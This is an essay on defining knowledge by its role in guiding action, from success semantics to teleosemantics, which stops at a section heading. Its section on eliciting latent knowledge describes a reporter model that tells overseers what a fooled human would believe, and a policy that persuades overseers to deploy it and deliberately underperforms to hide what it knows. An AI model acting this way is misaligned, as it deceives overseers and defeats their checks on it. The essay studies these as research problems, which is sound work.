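# Defining knowledge by its role in steering action toward goals

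## The proposal and the steps for applying it

An action-guidance definition of knowledge counts an internal state of a system as knowledge of a fact because the system succeeds at a goal by acting on that state. Philosophers of mind, control theorists and theoretical biologists have arrived at versions of this definition, mostly for their own purposes. AI safety researchers have a practical reason to care about it, because they want to find out what a machine knows without relying on what the machine says.

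An action-guidance definition of knowledge starts with a physical system, such as a person, a bacterium or a neural network, and does not require settling beforehand whether that system has beliefs. The usual philosophical analysis starts instead with a person's true belief and looks for what else it needs to count as knowledge, such as good reasons or a reliable source.

Alex Flint, an independent researcher, poses the underlying question in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). Flint asks how anybody could test the claim that knowledge is accumulating in one region of a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Flint also asks this about Conway's Game of Life, a simulated grid on which simple rules switch cells on and off. There the tester doesn't know how the supposed knowledge is encoded, and no line on the grid separates an agent from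 its surroundings.

Flint uses a robot vacuum cleaner to illustrate why this matters. Machine learning uses large-scale search to produce policies, the rules by which a system's inputs and internal states determine its actions, and engineers understand relatively little about how the resulting policies work internally. If Flint learned that his vacuum cleaner had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, he might switch it off. He would worry less if it had only stored some videos of people, even though the videos contain the raw data for that understanding. A good definition of knowledge should explain how the two cases differ.

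### Why correlation seems too little

The obvious test for whether knowledge is accumulating in a region is whether the region becomes more correlated with the rest of the container. Information theory measures this exactly with mutual information, the number of bits one variable provides about another, whether or not anything uses them. One bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. Suppose a coin lies under one of eight cups, each equally likely, with four on the left of a table and four on the right. Finding it takes three questions. A slip of paper that correctly names the side makes one of them unnecessary, so the slip and the coin's position share one bit. A slip that correctly names the cup shares all three bits, and a slip with a random number on it shares none.

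By this measure, far too many things have knowledge. Light that bounces off the Earth strikes a rock in orbit and leaves tiny marks that correlate with whatever the light came from, so by Flint's reckoning the rock acquires enormous mutual information with human affairs. A video camera is a stronger counterexample because anyone can play back its orderly recordings, whereas nobody could realistically decode the rock's marks. The camera's recordings of a room share more information with it than does the memory of a person who watched the room and forgot the details but understood how the place works.

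Further thought cannot close that gap. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that computing on a recording alone never produces a result that shares more information with the room than the recording does. So if a machine distills a week of footage into a working model of the household and then deletes the footage, by the correlation test it has gained no knowledge and very probably lost some.

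One reader replied under Flint's post that he accepted all this, including the rock, and would treat usable knowledge as a special case. That position is consistent, and the disagreement is partly over the word "knowledge". But it doesn't help the owner of the vacuum cleaner. He needs to tell a harmless recorder from a machine that can use what it has learned about him, and the recorder may well score higher on mutual information.

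A simple format isn't enough to make information usable either. Flint's example is a person who carves the moon's position into a piece of wood every night. The record is very simple, but a textbook of Newtonian mechanics would better equip a person to act. Use in action is a better candidate for the missing part. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint (2021) considers the idea that knowledge is whatever brings about effective, goal-directed action. He builds a test on this idea, then finds a case the test can't handle, in which someone draws an accurate map aboard a ship and the map is lost when the ship sinks.

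### The general form of the definition

The proposals in this family differ in their details, but they share a general form:

> A state K is knowledge of a fact F, relative to a goal G, when K matches F, a consumer uses K to select actions, and success at G depends on the match.

K is a state of some part of the system, such as the charge in a memory cell or the firing rate of a group of neurons, and that part could have been in a different state. F is a fact of the kind that a sentence can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of Susan, who knows that Alyssa is a musician, and distinguishes this propositional knowledge from being acquainted with Alyssa. Philosophers dispute how knowing a fact relates to knowing how to ride a bicycle, and the form above covers only facts.

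K also has content, which is the condition in the world that it represents, truly or falsely, as holding. K matches F when its content is F and F is the case. A memory cell that represents a door as open when the door is shut still has content, but it is not knowledge.

A goal is a set or ranking of outcomes used to judge success. A system can have a goal in this sense without wanting anything. The consumer is the part that uses K to select what the system does, and the producer is the part that makes K.

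That leaves the word "depends". Success depends on the match when the system would do worse at G if K had a mismatched value and everything else stayed as it was. In symbols, let *w* be the relevant condition of the world, *o* the system's other inputs, and *k* the value of K. The policy π turns these into an action, π(*o*, *k*), and a score S(π(*o*, *k*), *w*) records how well that action serves G when the world is in condition *w*. Now take a value *k* that matches *w* and a value *k′* that does not. Dependence means that

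S(π(*o*, *k*), *w*) > S(π(*o*, *k′*), *w*),

at least on average over the situations that matter.

The camera shows that a recording can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. Its recording of an empty hallway matches the hallway, but no consumer acts on it. If the camera is wired to a controller that opens one of two doors depending on whether the hallway is empty, a consumer does select actions by the recording. But if both doors lead to the same place, a visitor who wants to get through will do so either way, so the match makes no difference. If the camera is instead wired to a lock that opens only when the hallway is empty, and the goal is that visitors never meet, the same recording satisfies the whole definition.

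Pointing at a region of the shipping container identifies only a candidate for K. It leaves the other parts of the definition unspecified, including the consumer, which may lie outside the region, and the goal, which has no location. On this view, the claim that knowledge is accumulating in the region can't be tested until someone specifies those parts.

This falls short of what Flint wanted, which was a definition at the level of physics that takes no agent for granted. When a reader pressed him, he agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but he asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact, inscribed with deep facts about the universe, that any intelligent species could decode. A defender of the action-guidance definition has to say that the difference lies in what some consumer does, or would do, with the artifact.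 The approach is weak here because it is unclear whether "would do" is allowed, and for which consumers.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The easy way to find out what people know is to ask them. Some variation on asking is also the most common approach with deep learning models, according to the research group EleutherAI's page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this might fail.

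"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imagined AI system that runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators built to protect a diamond. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People judge samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then looks through many action sequences for one whose predicted footage this model rates highly. Many of the sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge the footage instead.

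A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can also yield excellent footage. It seems the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, since it correctly predicted what the camera would show after the camera had stopped showing the room. Christiano and colleagues argue that it could not have done this without that knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report facts that bear on its predictions but never appear on camera.

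A natural first attempt is to add a second output, the reporter, which draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Its trainers can only grade it where they are sure of the right answer, so they train on easy cases and hope that honest answers carry over to hard ones. But two very different reporters would get full marks on the easy cases:

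- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal states into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and checks whether that place is inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and outputs that belief.

The translator and the human simulator give the same answers as long as people can tell what happened. They differ when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, because the simulator then answers that the diamond is safe. The training data give no reason to prefer the translator. If the trainers ever mislabel a case, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues also consider better data, for instance from a person who operates the vault, deliberately tries to fool other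 people and then labels the case truthfully. For each remedy, they construct another bad reporter that would pass the training.

This argument is about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find, and they want a method that works even if it finds the bad one. But that possibility alone makes a system's own answers unreliable evidence of what it knows.

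Christiano and colleagues count a bad reporter against a training method only if the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows the answer is wrong. As a rule of thumb for what "knows" means here, they suggest that the model most likely knows an event occurred if it correctly predicts the event's observable consequences while its answer denies that the event occurred. This is close to an action-guidance definition of knowledge, but it uses prediction in place of action.

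The general form can also be applied to the vault as a whole, because the search procedure selects actions by the predictor's forecasts. Let K be an internal state of the predictor that tracks whether a plan will disable the camera, and let G be footage that people rate highly. If K were wrong, the forecast would be wrong too, and the system would tend to pick plans with disappointing footage, so K is knowledge relative to that goal. Now suppose G is a safe diamond, and the system picks a plan that removes the diamond and fakes the picture. Here an accurate K contributes to the failure, since the search might have passed over that plan if K had been mistaken. K therefore doesn't qualify as knowledge relative to a safe diamond in this case. Anyone worried about the vault will want to count K as knowledge, but that requires naming a goal the vault's owner never intended.

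In Flint's harsher version of the worry, a policy might come to understand its own training process and choose outputs that persuade its overseers to deploy it. He adds that the system's bets would be no more trustworthy than its answers, because it might accept losses now to look unintelligent. Losing a bet on purpose is an action, so just watching what the system does does not solve the problem. But the pretense relies on the hidden knowledge, so an investigator who can alter the internal state and see whether the pretense then fails has evidence that does not come from the system's answers.

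### A delivery robot

Trained networks are too complicated to work through by hand, so the following example uses an invented robot that has all the parts the definition mentions.

The robot arrives at a junction with a parcel. The recipient is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A sensor sets one memory bit, M, to "left" or "right", and it is correct 90% of the time, whichever side the recipient is on. The robot turns to the side that M indicates. It gets one turn per trip and has no other information about where the recipient is.

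K is the setting of M on a given trip, and F is the fact that the recipient is on the left, or that the recipient is on the right. The sensor is the producer and the steering is the consumer. The policy is to turn left if M reads "left" and otherwise to turn right. Finding the recipient is the natural choice for G, though the hardware does not determine the goal.

### The questions to answer, in order

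To reach a verdict on whether M is knowledge that someone else could check, one has to answer several questions in order, because the later ones have no definite answer until the earlier ones are settled.

1. Which definition? Some versions derive the content of M from the conditions under which the robot's actions succeed. Others derive it from what the steering needs M to correspond to if the steering is to do its job. The two can disagree about what M represents, and so about what would count as a match.

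2. Whose goal? The manufacturer wants parcels delivered, while a thief who has reprogrammed the robot wants them somewhere else. A goal may come from the system's history, from its design or from the stipulation of whoever is asking. Sometimes none of these is available, and then one has to infer the goal and the knowledge from the same behavior, which usually fits more than one combination of the two.

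3. How much does success depend on the state? A way to find out is scrambling: replace M by a random draw that breaks its correlation with the recipient's position, and see how far the rate of deliveries falls. The answer comes as a quantity, so one also has to decide how much is enough.

4. Is it luck or wiring? A robot with a broken sensor will sometimes turn the right way by accident. Another robot, built only to turn left, will do splendidly in a building where all the recipients are on the left. Both succeed, and in neither case is it clear that the machine knows where anybody is.

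5. What does good performance prove? Often an investigator has only a record of success and no access to anything like M. Several theorems, from control theory and from more recent work on AI agents, start from good enough performance under stated conditions and draw conclusions about what the system must contain. The conditions carry much of the weight, and the thing the theorems establish is not always knowledge in the sense of the general form.

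6. What if there is no goal? A pure predictor outputs forecasts and does not select actions to bring outcomes about, so there is nothing obvious to put in the place of G. One can withhold the verdict, count accurate forecasting as the goal, or borrow the goal of whoever acts on the forecasts. The predictor in the SmartVault is in this position until someone connects it to a search procedure.

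## Choosing between success-based and consumer-based definitions

A state can match a fact only if it has content, and the general form does not specify what gives it that content. The label "left" on the delivery robot's memory bit does not, because an engineer could swap the two labels in the manual without changing any deliveries. Two families of theories derive content from use in action. Success semantics derives a belief's content from the conditions under which actions based on it succeed. Teleosemantics derives content from biological or other functions, and in its best-known versions the functions that matter most are those of the consumer.

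### Success semantics

The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1927 considered a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) quotes the passage. Ramsey counts the chicken's behavior as a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous simply because the behavior is useful if and only if they are. The belief is true when the behavior is useful.

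In 1990 J. T. Whyte turned this remark into a theory of belief in general. A belief combines with a desire to cause an action, and the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that this action will satisfy the desire. If someone wants a cookie and a brain state sends them to the cupboard, that state is the belief that the cookies are in the cupboard, because going there gets them a cookie if the cookies are there. For the robot, delivering the parcel takes the place of satisfying a desire. The "left" setting makes the robot turn left, and turning left delivers the parcel if the recipient is on the left, so the setting means that the recipient is on the left. We can work this out without knowing the robot's history or looking inside its sensor.

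The word "guarantees" is a problem because an action depends on more than one belief. A person going to the cupboard for cookies also relies on beliefs about where the cupboard is, and the philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that any of these could misdirect the action even if the belief about the cookies is true. Defenders of the theory reply with something like simultaneous equations. Suppose the belief about the cookies, B1, leads to action A1 when combined with beliefs B2 and B3, to A2 with B4 and B5, and to A3 with B6 and B7. The content of B1 is then the one condition that guarantees the success of A1 if B2 and B3 are true, of A2 if B4 and B5 are true, and so on. The other beliefs have equations of their own. This reply is reasonable, but a system with many internal states and only a few behaviors may not provide enough equations to determine what each state means.

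Blackburn and Robert Brandom also pointed out that an action can fail even when every belief behind it is true. The cupboard may be locked, for example, and the person may never have thought about locks. Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way, and that this "no-impediment belief" is false when the cupboard is locked. Nanay replies with a dilemma that seems decisive against the guarantee. If the no-impediment belief is something people need in order to be motivated, it may not exist, since failing to believe that the cupboard is locked isn't the same as believing that it is open, and people often try things they think merely might work. If the belief is instead defined as whatever else must be true for the action to succeed, the guarantee holds trivially.

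The guarantee also distorts verdicts about machines. Suppose that on one trip in twenty, regardless of what the sensor does, a cleaning cart blocks whichever corridor the robot picks. The condition that guarantees a delivery after a left turn is now that the recipient is on the left *and* no cart is in the way. If that is what "left" means, and likewise for "right", M is correct on only 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of trips, although the sensor is correct on 90%, because M also counts as wrong when there is a cart in the way, which its sensor can't detect.

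Nanay avoids the problem by returning to Ramsey, who never meant to cover beliefs that people express in words. Nanay applies the idea only to the mental states that immediately precede action. When such a state is correct, it is more likely to guide the action well, but success is not guaranteed. A University of Alberta master's thesis, also called *Success Semantics*, extends this to beliefs in general. On its account, a true belief raises the probability of success whether or not the agent's other representations are accurate.

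But many things raise the probability of success. A charged battery helps the robot deliver parcels, yet M does not represent the battery. Comparing actions rules out the battery, because a charged battery is equally useful whichever way the robot turns, while a recipient on the left makes a left turn better than a right one. But a cart in the right-hand corridor also makes a left turn better, so more than one candidate remains.

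Success-based definitions must also explain the content of desires, because success means satisfying a desire. If a desire for cherries is whatever state combines with true beliefs to bring about cherries, then the theory explains beliefs by desires and desires by beliefs. Whyte tried to break the circle with "basic" desires, whose content is, roughly, the outcome that makes the desire go away and reinforces the behavior that led to it. But someone who can't tell imitation cherries from real ones will go back to the stall that sold her the imitations, even if she wanted only real ones. So Whyte added that the outcome must go on having these effects however much her perception improves. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that nobody can say what counts as an improvement without already knowing what she wants. Jake Chandler argued that Whyte's method doesn't account for desires that aren't basic.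 An investigator who stipulates the goal avoids these problems, but then the verdict holds only relative to that stipulation.

### Millikan's producer and consumer

The philosopher Ruth Millikan starts from a historical definition of function. A thing's function is, roughly, the effect for which selection preserved earlier things of its kind, as it preserved hearts for pumping blood. *In Defense of Proper Functions* stresses that a device cannot always perform its function. A signal can therefore be wrong, because it can have the function of corresponding to something and fail to do so.

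Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, analyzes these calls in Millikan's terms, and the analysis of the eagle call goes like this:

1. Identify the producer and the consumer. One monkey gives the call and other monkeys respond to it. Selection must have fitted the two roles to each other.
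2. Find the function of the response. Monkeys look up when they hear the call, and looking up helped their ancestors escape and survive.
3. Find the condition under which the response has that effect. Looking up helps when an eagle is near. Otherwise it is a waste of effort.
4. That condition is the content of the call, and the producer's function is to give the call when the condition holds.

The call's meaning does not depend on what usually causes it. Papineau argues that the call would still mean "eagle" even if the monkeys were so jumpy that clouds and airplanes set off most of their eagle calls. Selection can favor a signal that is usually false, because a false alarm only makes the monkeys look up, while missing an eagle may get one of them killed. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilize an egg, although nearly all sperm die without doing it.

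The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) give the example of sensory and motor systems that cooperate to grasp a cup. The signal between them works by corresponding to the cup's location, and the receiver's function determines which correspondence matters.

New signals seem to pose a problem because they have no history of success. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, gives the usual answer with honeybees. The angle of a bee's dance relative to gravity gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the number of waggles gives the distance. Selection favored the whole rule that maps dances to places, so a dance that no bee has performed before still has content. One could say the same of a number that a machine's memory has never held before.

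### Papineau's version, Dretske's, and a case that divides them

David Papineau's general formula is that if a consumer responds to R with behavior B, and its purpose is to achieve E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B leads to E. "Ensures" sounds like Whyte's guarantee again, and it would make "left" also represent that no cleaning carts are in the way. Papineau has a better remedy than no-impediment beliefs, which is Karen Neander's idea of a specific function, the most immediate effect a component is supposed to have within the larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, and it has done this even if the lungs fail to put oxygen in the blood. Similarly, the robot's steering has done its job once the robot heads toward the recipient, even if a cart blocks the way further along. So "left" means only that the recipient is on the left, and M is correct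 on 90% of trips.

Papineau also explains desires by their specific functions. A desire for water fulfills its function when water gets into the body, even if the stomach is malfunctioning and the water does no good. A belief that guides the search for water then represents whatever condition makes the search succeed. This is close to Whyte's result, but the desire gets its content from selection rather than reinforcement.

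The method depends on how one divides a system into components. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, most of which are presumably insects. Jerry Fodor asked why the brain state behind the snap should mean "flying insect" rather than "small black moving thing", and one could equally propose "nutrient source". Papineau answers that the state belongs to the prey-catching system, whose specific function is to catch flying insects, not to swallow or digest them. He had argued in 2003 that the content was indeterminate, but changed his mind after coming to appreciate Neander's idea. Neander, however, used the idea to conclude that the state means "small black thing".

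In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske starts with what an internal state indicates. He describes how a state that regularly occurs when some condition holds can become a cause of movement because it indicates that condition. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever when a light is on. Some state of its brain indicates the light, and training makes that state a cause of pressing. Indicating the light is now the state's function, so the state misrepresents if it later occurs when the light is off. Dretske thought a state had to acquire this role through learning. Natural selection can explain why there are animals wired in a certain way, but in his view it doesn't explain why a state in a particular animal causes a particular movement.

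Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu, which Papineau discusses, shows how much these theories can differ. The kimu are simple creatures whose only predators are the snorf, which hunt them at dawn. A mutation causes one kimu to detect red things and approach them. At dawn it climbs a hill to see the red sunrise. Snorf are bad at climbing hills, so the kimu is safer there and the mutation spreads. What does the kimu's internal state represent when it detects something red?

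On Millikan's and Papineau's accounts, the kimu's state represents something like "no snorf that way", because approaching red things benefited the kimu only under that condition. Pietroski finds this absurd because the kimu's senses track redness and have nothing to do with snorf. On Dretske's approach, red is the natural candidate, because the state indicates red everywhere but indicates safety only on hills at dawn. But the state wouldn't be a belief, since the kimu were born with this disposition rather than learning it. Success semantics assigns no content until we specify a desire. The content is "red" if the kimu want to reach red things and "no snorf" if they want to stay alive.

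Papineau replies that people who share Pietroski's intuition are imagining a richer creature than the story describes. If the kimu's vision also helped it find apples and avoid blood, the content would be whatever makes all these behaviors succeed, which could well be redness. When a machine's internal state controls only one behavior, a consumer-based definition may assign it a content that the machine cannot sense. An investigator can look for other behaviors that use the same state, which would make a more ordinary content easier to justify.

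### Can content defined by success explain success?

People often explain success by true belief. For example, John got his beer because he believed, correctly, that there was one in the fridge. In 1996 Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that theories like these undermine such explanations. If having a true belief partly consists in being set up to succeed, saying that someone succeeded because his belief was true doesn't help explain his success. Nicholas Shea developed the objection in 2007, comparing such explanations to the one in Molière that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

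The same complaint applies to the inequality that defined dependence, on which a system scores higher with a matching value of K than with a mismatched one. Suppose the content of each value of K is defined as the set of conditions in which the resulting action succeeds. Then a matching value leads to success and a mismatched value leads to failure, so the inequality holds automatically. It is a real test only if something besides success in the case at hand determines the content.

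Shea's remedy was to add a condition on the producer's side, that R must carry information about C. As Artiga reports the definition, this means that within some region, and for some common natural reason, C is more likely when R occurs than when it doesn't. The delivery robot easily meets this condition, because the recipient is on the left 90% of the time when M reads "left" and 10% of the time when it reads "right". Shea thought the condition would restore content's role in the explanation, since correlation is not defined by success.

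Artiga doubts that correlational information can do so much. A single signal can carry information in this sense about many things. The low-frequency calls of fin whales carry information about the breeding season, the presence of a male and the absence of sea ice. The flash that attracts a male *Photinus* firefly makes it more likely that a willing female is nearby, but it also makes a predator more likely, because *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flash and eat the males that come. A false signal also carries exactly as much of this information as a true one of the same type, so the information can't explain why one led to success and the other didn't. Shea's condition has trouble with new signals too. If a bee performs a dance for the first time ever and there is no food at the place it indicates, no correlation exists between that dance and that place, so the dance has no content under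 Shea's condition.

The last problem may be less serious for Shea's later theory. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) treats structural correspondence, like correlation, as a relation that a system can exploit, with the cognitive map in the rat's hippocampus as an example. A location on a map can be new even though the map's structure isn't.

Millikan replied to Shea that one can explain success by the truth of a representation without referring to natural information. She accepted that simple representational systems need information as input, but proposed a different kind, which she calls locally recurrent natural information. According to Artiga, she agreed with Shea that citing a true belief at least excludes other causes of success, such as luck, but denied that the explanation is as thin as Shea claimed.

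Artiga's own defense of Millikan relies on the difference between past and present successes. The eagle call's meaning depends on the escapes of earlier monkeys. Today's escape isn't part of that history, so the truth of today's call can help explain the escape without circularity. Artiga compares this with the difference between an adaptation, which was useful in the past, and a trait that is useful now. Elephants' tusks are probably an adaptation, but poachers have made them a liability.

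This answers the charge of circularity. Godfrey-Smith's complaint works against a definition that fixes content by the same success that the content is supposed to explain, and he himself noted that teleosemantics relies on past success. Shea's point about thinness still has some force. If earlier trips fixed M's content, then learning that the robot succeeded because M was true is learning that M did this time what it did before. This doesn't explain how M came to be right, which requires mentioning the sensor. But Shea needs the sensor to be part of what M *means*, and that doesn't follow.

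One might also explain success without appealing to truth. *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection* (Wrenn, 2021) describes a standard way to do this for particular successes, such as saying that the robot succeeded because it turned left and the recipient was on the left. Critics answer that such paraphrases lose the generality of the original explanation. Someone investigating a machine wants that generality, and can get it by fixing a state's content on one set of trials and measuring on another set how success depends on that content being true.

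### From content to knowledge

All these theories allow content to be false, so none of them is yet a definition of knowledge. For a state to be knowledge, it must at least be true, come from a reliable enough process, and be true because that process worked. Mann and Pain distinguish correspondence, which is a relation between one particular state and one particular condition, from correlation, which is measured across many such pairs. This helps separate truth, which is correspondence on this trip, from reliability, which is correlation across trips. A robot can have a true state and a usually reliable sensor without the state being true because the sensor worked, for example if the sensor fails and a power surge happens to set M correctly.

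Millikan discussed the subject in a 1984 paper, "Naturalist Reflections on Knowledge", and her theory of functions suggests how to supply the link. A producer's ancestors matched their signals to the world on the occasions that led selection to preserve them, and there is an explanation of how they did so. A present state could count as knowledge when it is true and the same explanation accounts for its truth. The power surge case does not meet this condition.

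But a signal can serve its function without being reliable. Suppose only one eagle call in twenty is true, and a monkey gives a true one after seeing a real eagle in the normal way. The producer has done what selection favored. It is much less clear whether the monkeys that hear the call know there is an eagle, because they would also have looked up if a cloud had prompted the call. Shea's information condition doesn't settle this either, since a call that raises the probability of an eagle from 1% to 5% satisfies it. An investigator therefore has to choose and defend a separate standard of reliability.

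Hetherington, in *Knowledge as Potential for Action*, defends a more radical view he calls practicalism, on which knowing a fact just is having certain abilities. Someone who knows that 58 + 68 = 126 can calculate the sum, accept the answer and assert it, and for Hetherington the knowledge consists of these abilities rather than an underlying belief. He argues that when we look inward, we find only the calculating, accepting and asserting, never a persisting belief. A belief may strengthen the knowledge by enabling the person to do more with it, but knowledge doesn't have to be a form of belief.

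Treating knowledge as an ability provides both reliability and the non-accidental link, because an ability holds across many occasions and a correct answer that comes from it is not a fluke. For the robot, knowing where the recipient is would mean being able, over a suitable range of trips, to turn the right way and perhaps to do other things that depend on the recipient's location.

Hetherington considers what he calls the order-of-explanation objection, that people can do these things because they know the fact. He answers with an argument from Gilbert Ryle. If every intelligent action had to be guided by knowledge of a fact, then applying that knowledge would be another intelligent action requiring further knowledge, without end. So some intelligent actions need no such guidance. Hetherington assumes for the sake of argument that Ryle is right, and uses this to argue that his own view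 is possible.

The regress doesn't show that knowledge of facts never guides action, though. The robot's wiring makes its steering respond to M without any further knowledge, so the regress never starts. M takes its value before the robot turns and helps explain the turn. When a machine contains a state like this, the order-of-explanation objection has considerable force. Practicalism is more attractive when an investigator can test abilities but can't find any particular state that underlies them. The verdict then applies to the whole system, and the investigator has no particular state to scramble.

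For the delivery robot, a consumer-based definition with specific functions is the best default. It allows M to be false, doesn't count failures caused by the cleaning carts as errors in M, and leaves how much success depends on M to be measured. Its main disadvantage is that someone has to establish what the steering is for. If nobody can, a success-based definition with a stipulated goal still works, provided that the trips used to fix M's content aren't also used to test it. Under any definition of content in the table, knowledge also requires truth, reliability and a non-accidental link.

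| Definition | What it requires | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Success semantics, with a guarantee | A goal or desire, and a condition that guarantees the success of actions based on the state | Unforeseen obstacles become part of the content; desires need their own account; success in the same case can't test the definition |
| Success semantics, with raised probability | A goal or desire, and a condition that makes success more likely | Many conditions qualify, so the content may remain unsettled |
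| Producer and consumer | Two parts that selection fitted to each other, and a history of success | Needs the history; can attribute contents the system has no way to sense |
| Consumer with a specific function | The same, plus a division of the system into components | Different divisions can give different contents |
| Recruited indicator | A state that indicates a condition and comes to cause movement through learning because it does | Excludes innate responses |
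| Consumer plus information | A consumer-based content that also correlates with the state | Correlation is cheap, and new signals may have no content |
| Knowledge as ability | A bundle of abilities, with no particular internal state | Someone must choose which abilities count; no state to locate or scramble |

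## Fixing the goal from history, design or stipulation

Computing the scores in the dependence inequality requires first naming a goal. Suppose the delivery robot's memory bit M correctly indicates the recipient's side, and the robot stays the same while the goal varies. If the goal is to find the recipient, the robot scores 1 with this value of M and would score 0 with the opposite value. If the goal is to avoid the recipient, these scores are reversed. If the goal is to end up in the left-hand corridor, a correct M helps when the recipient is on the left and does equal harm when the recipient is on the right, so on average it makes no difference.

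Taking the goal from history, design or stipulation avoids inferring it from present behavior. That inference could be criticized as circular because the same behavior is also the evidence for what the system knows. But the account can still be circular if one can't state the goal without mentioning the system's knowledge. For example, if the robot's goal were "to act sensibly on what it knows", an investigator would have to find out what the robot knows before testing whether M is knowledge.

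### Selection history

Philosophers call functions in Millikan's sense "selected effects", because they come from past selection. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of red-backed salamanders, which forage less when the water around them carries odors typical of garter snakes. A salamander that forages less gets less food and fewer chances to mate, so the response benefits it only when a predator is near. Selection preserved the response because it helped salamanders escape predators, so escaping predators is the goal to use when asking whether a salamander's internal state is knowledge of a snake.

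A thing can persist because of an effect without having that effect as its function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, mentions a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. It would be odd to call poisoning people the leak's function.

One can state the salamander's goal without mentioning what any salamander knows, as long as the goal comes from the function of the response. Some theories start instead from the function of the internal state, which is to carry information about predators. If carrying that information were the goal, the standard of success would already include most of what the definition is supposed to test.

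In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning vaporizes him in a swamp and, by a fluke, an exact molecular copy of him forms from other matter. This Swampman greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so nothing in him was selected for its effects. If goals come only from selection, Swampman has none, and his internal states are not knowledge of anything, even though he would find Davidson's house as easily as Davidson would.

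Peters (2014) explains in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that Millikan and Papineau both reply that Swampman is imaginary and their theories are about real creatures. Papineau compares the objection to arguing that water isn't H2O because we can imagine some other substance playing the role of water. He concedes that real Swampmen would threaten the theory. A theorist might dismiss a few for the sake of a simpler theory, but if there were many, and no good reason to dismiss them, the theory would be false.

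Peters answers with a case that he thinks must have happened. Some creature was the first to acquire, by random mutation, an internal state that responded to something in its surroundings and caused helpful behavior. Its offspring inherited the state and behaved the same way. The state has a short history of selection in the offspring, so it can represent something in them, but not in the parent. Gradual evolution doesn't remove the problem, because there must still have been a first state that qualified. A defender of selected effects can accept this, since functions have to begin somewhere. But the result is awkward for anyone who wants to predict what a creature can do, because the parent could use the state just as well as its offspring.

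### Functions without a long history

Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, rejects the historical account for a different reason. That account derives the function of a heart from what earlier hearts did, so it needs a way to tell which earlier things were hearts. The most plausible way is by their function, which makes the account circular. Nanay therefore defines function without mentioning other things of the same kind. Roughly, the function of a trait is F if doing F would contribute to the organism's fitness. More exactly, leaving aside the actual situation, some fairly close possible situations in which the trait does F and this contributes to fitness must be closer to the actual one than any in which it does F without contributing to fitness.

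Swampman's heart has the function of pumping blood on this account, because pumping would help him survive. A heart that skips a beat has the same function, because pumping would help even though the heart isn't pumping at that moment. The word "close" excludes absurd functions. Wiggling your ears would improve your fitness if it killed approaching predators, but no situation in which this happens is close enough to matter. Nanay accepts that what counts as close depends on what one is trying to explain.

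Shea has two objections to functions that depend on future or merely possible benefits. First, almost any effect would be beneficial in some circumstances, so there are too many functions unless history specifies the relevant circumstances. Second, a benefit that hasn't happened can't explain why the system behaves as it does. The second is less serious for someone who only needs a standard of success, which doesn't have to explain where the behavior came from. The first is harder to avoid, because if the investigator's interests determine which situations are close, they also help to determine the goal. Fitness can be stated as a goal without mentioning knowledge, but a delivery robot has no fitness, so Nanay's definition doesn't apply to it unless someone substitutes another benefit.

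Shea also uses history to fix a system's function, but counts much more than evolutionary history. An outcome can be a system's function because producing it contributed to evolutionary success, because the system learned to produce it through feedback, or because producing it helped an organism persist. If a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, then making the parent smile is a function of the clapping, whatever the child's ancestors did. Shea also requires the system to produce the outcome robustly, meaning from a range of starting points and despite disturbances.

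Under this definition, Swampman has no functions when he first appears but soon acquires some. Shea's own example is a robot that assembles itself by chance when an earthquake hits an engineer's workshop, then moves along the bench and stops at a certain point. If a fault later makes it stop somewhere else, there is at first no answer to whether it has failed at its old goal or succeeded at a new one. But if the robot has recharged from a power source at the original point, reaching that point helps explain why it is still running, so stopping elsewhere is a failure. Shea's formal definition counts persistence only for organisms, but he also describes a version in which recharging fixes the robot's target, so it learns to return.

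The different kinds of history can conflict. When a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centers of its brain, learning gives the lever-pressing a function, although it does nothing for the rat's survival or its offspring. An investigator who uses history to fix the goal therefore has to specify which kind. One can state all these goals without mentioning what the system knows, because they are outcomes such as a smile, a recharged battery or a stimulated brain.

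### Design and reuse

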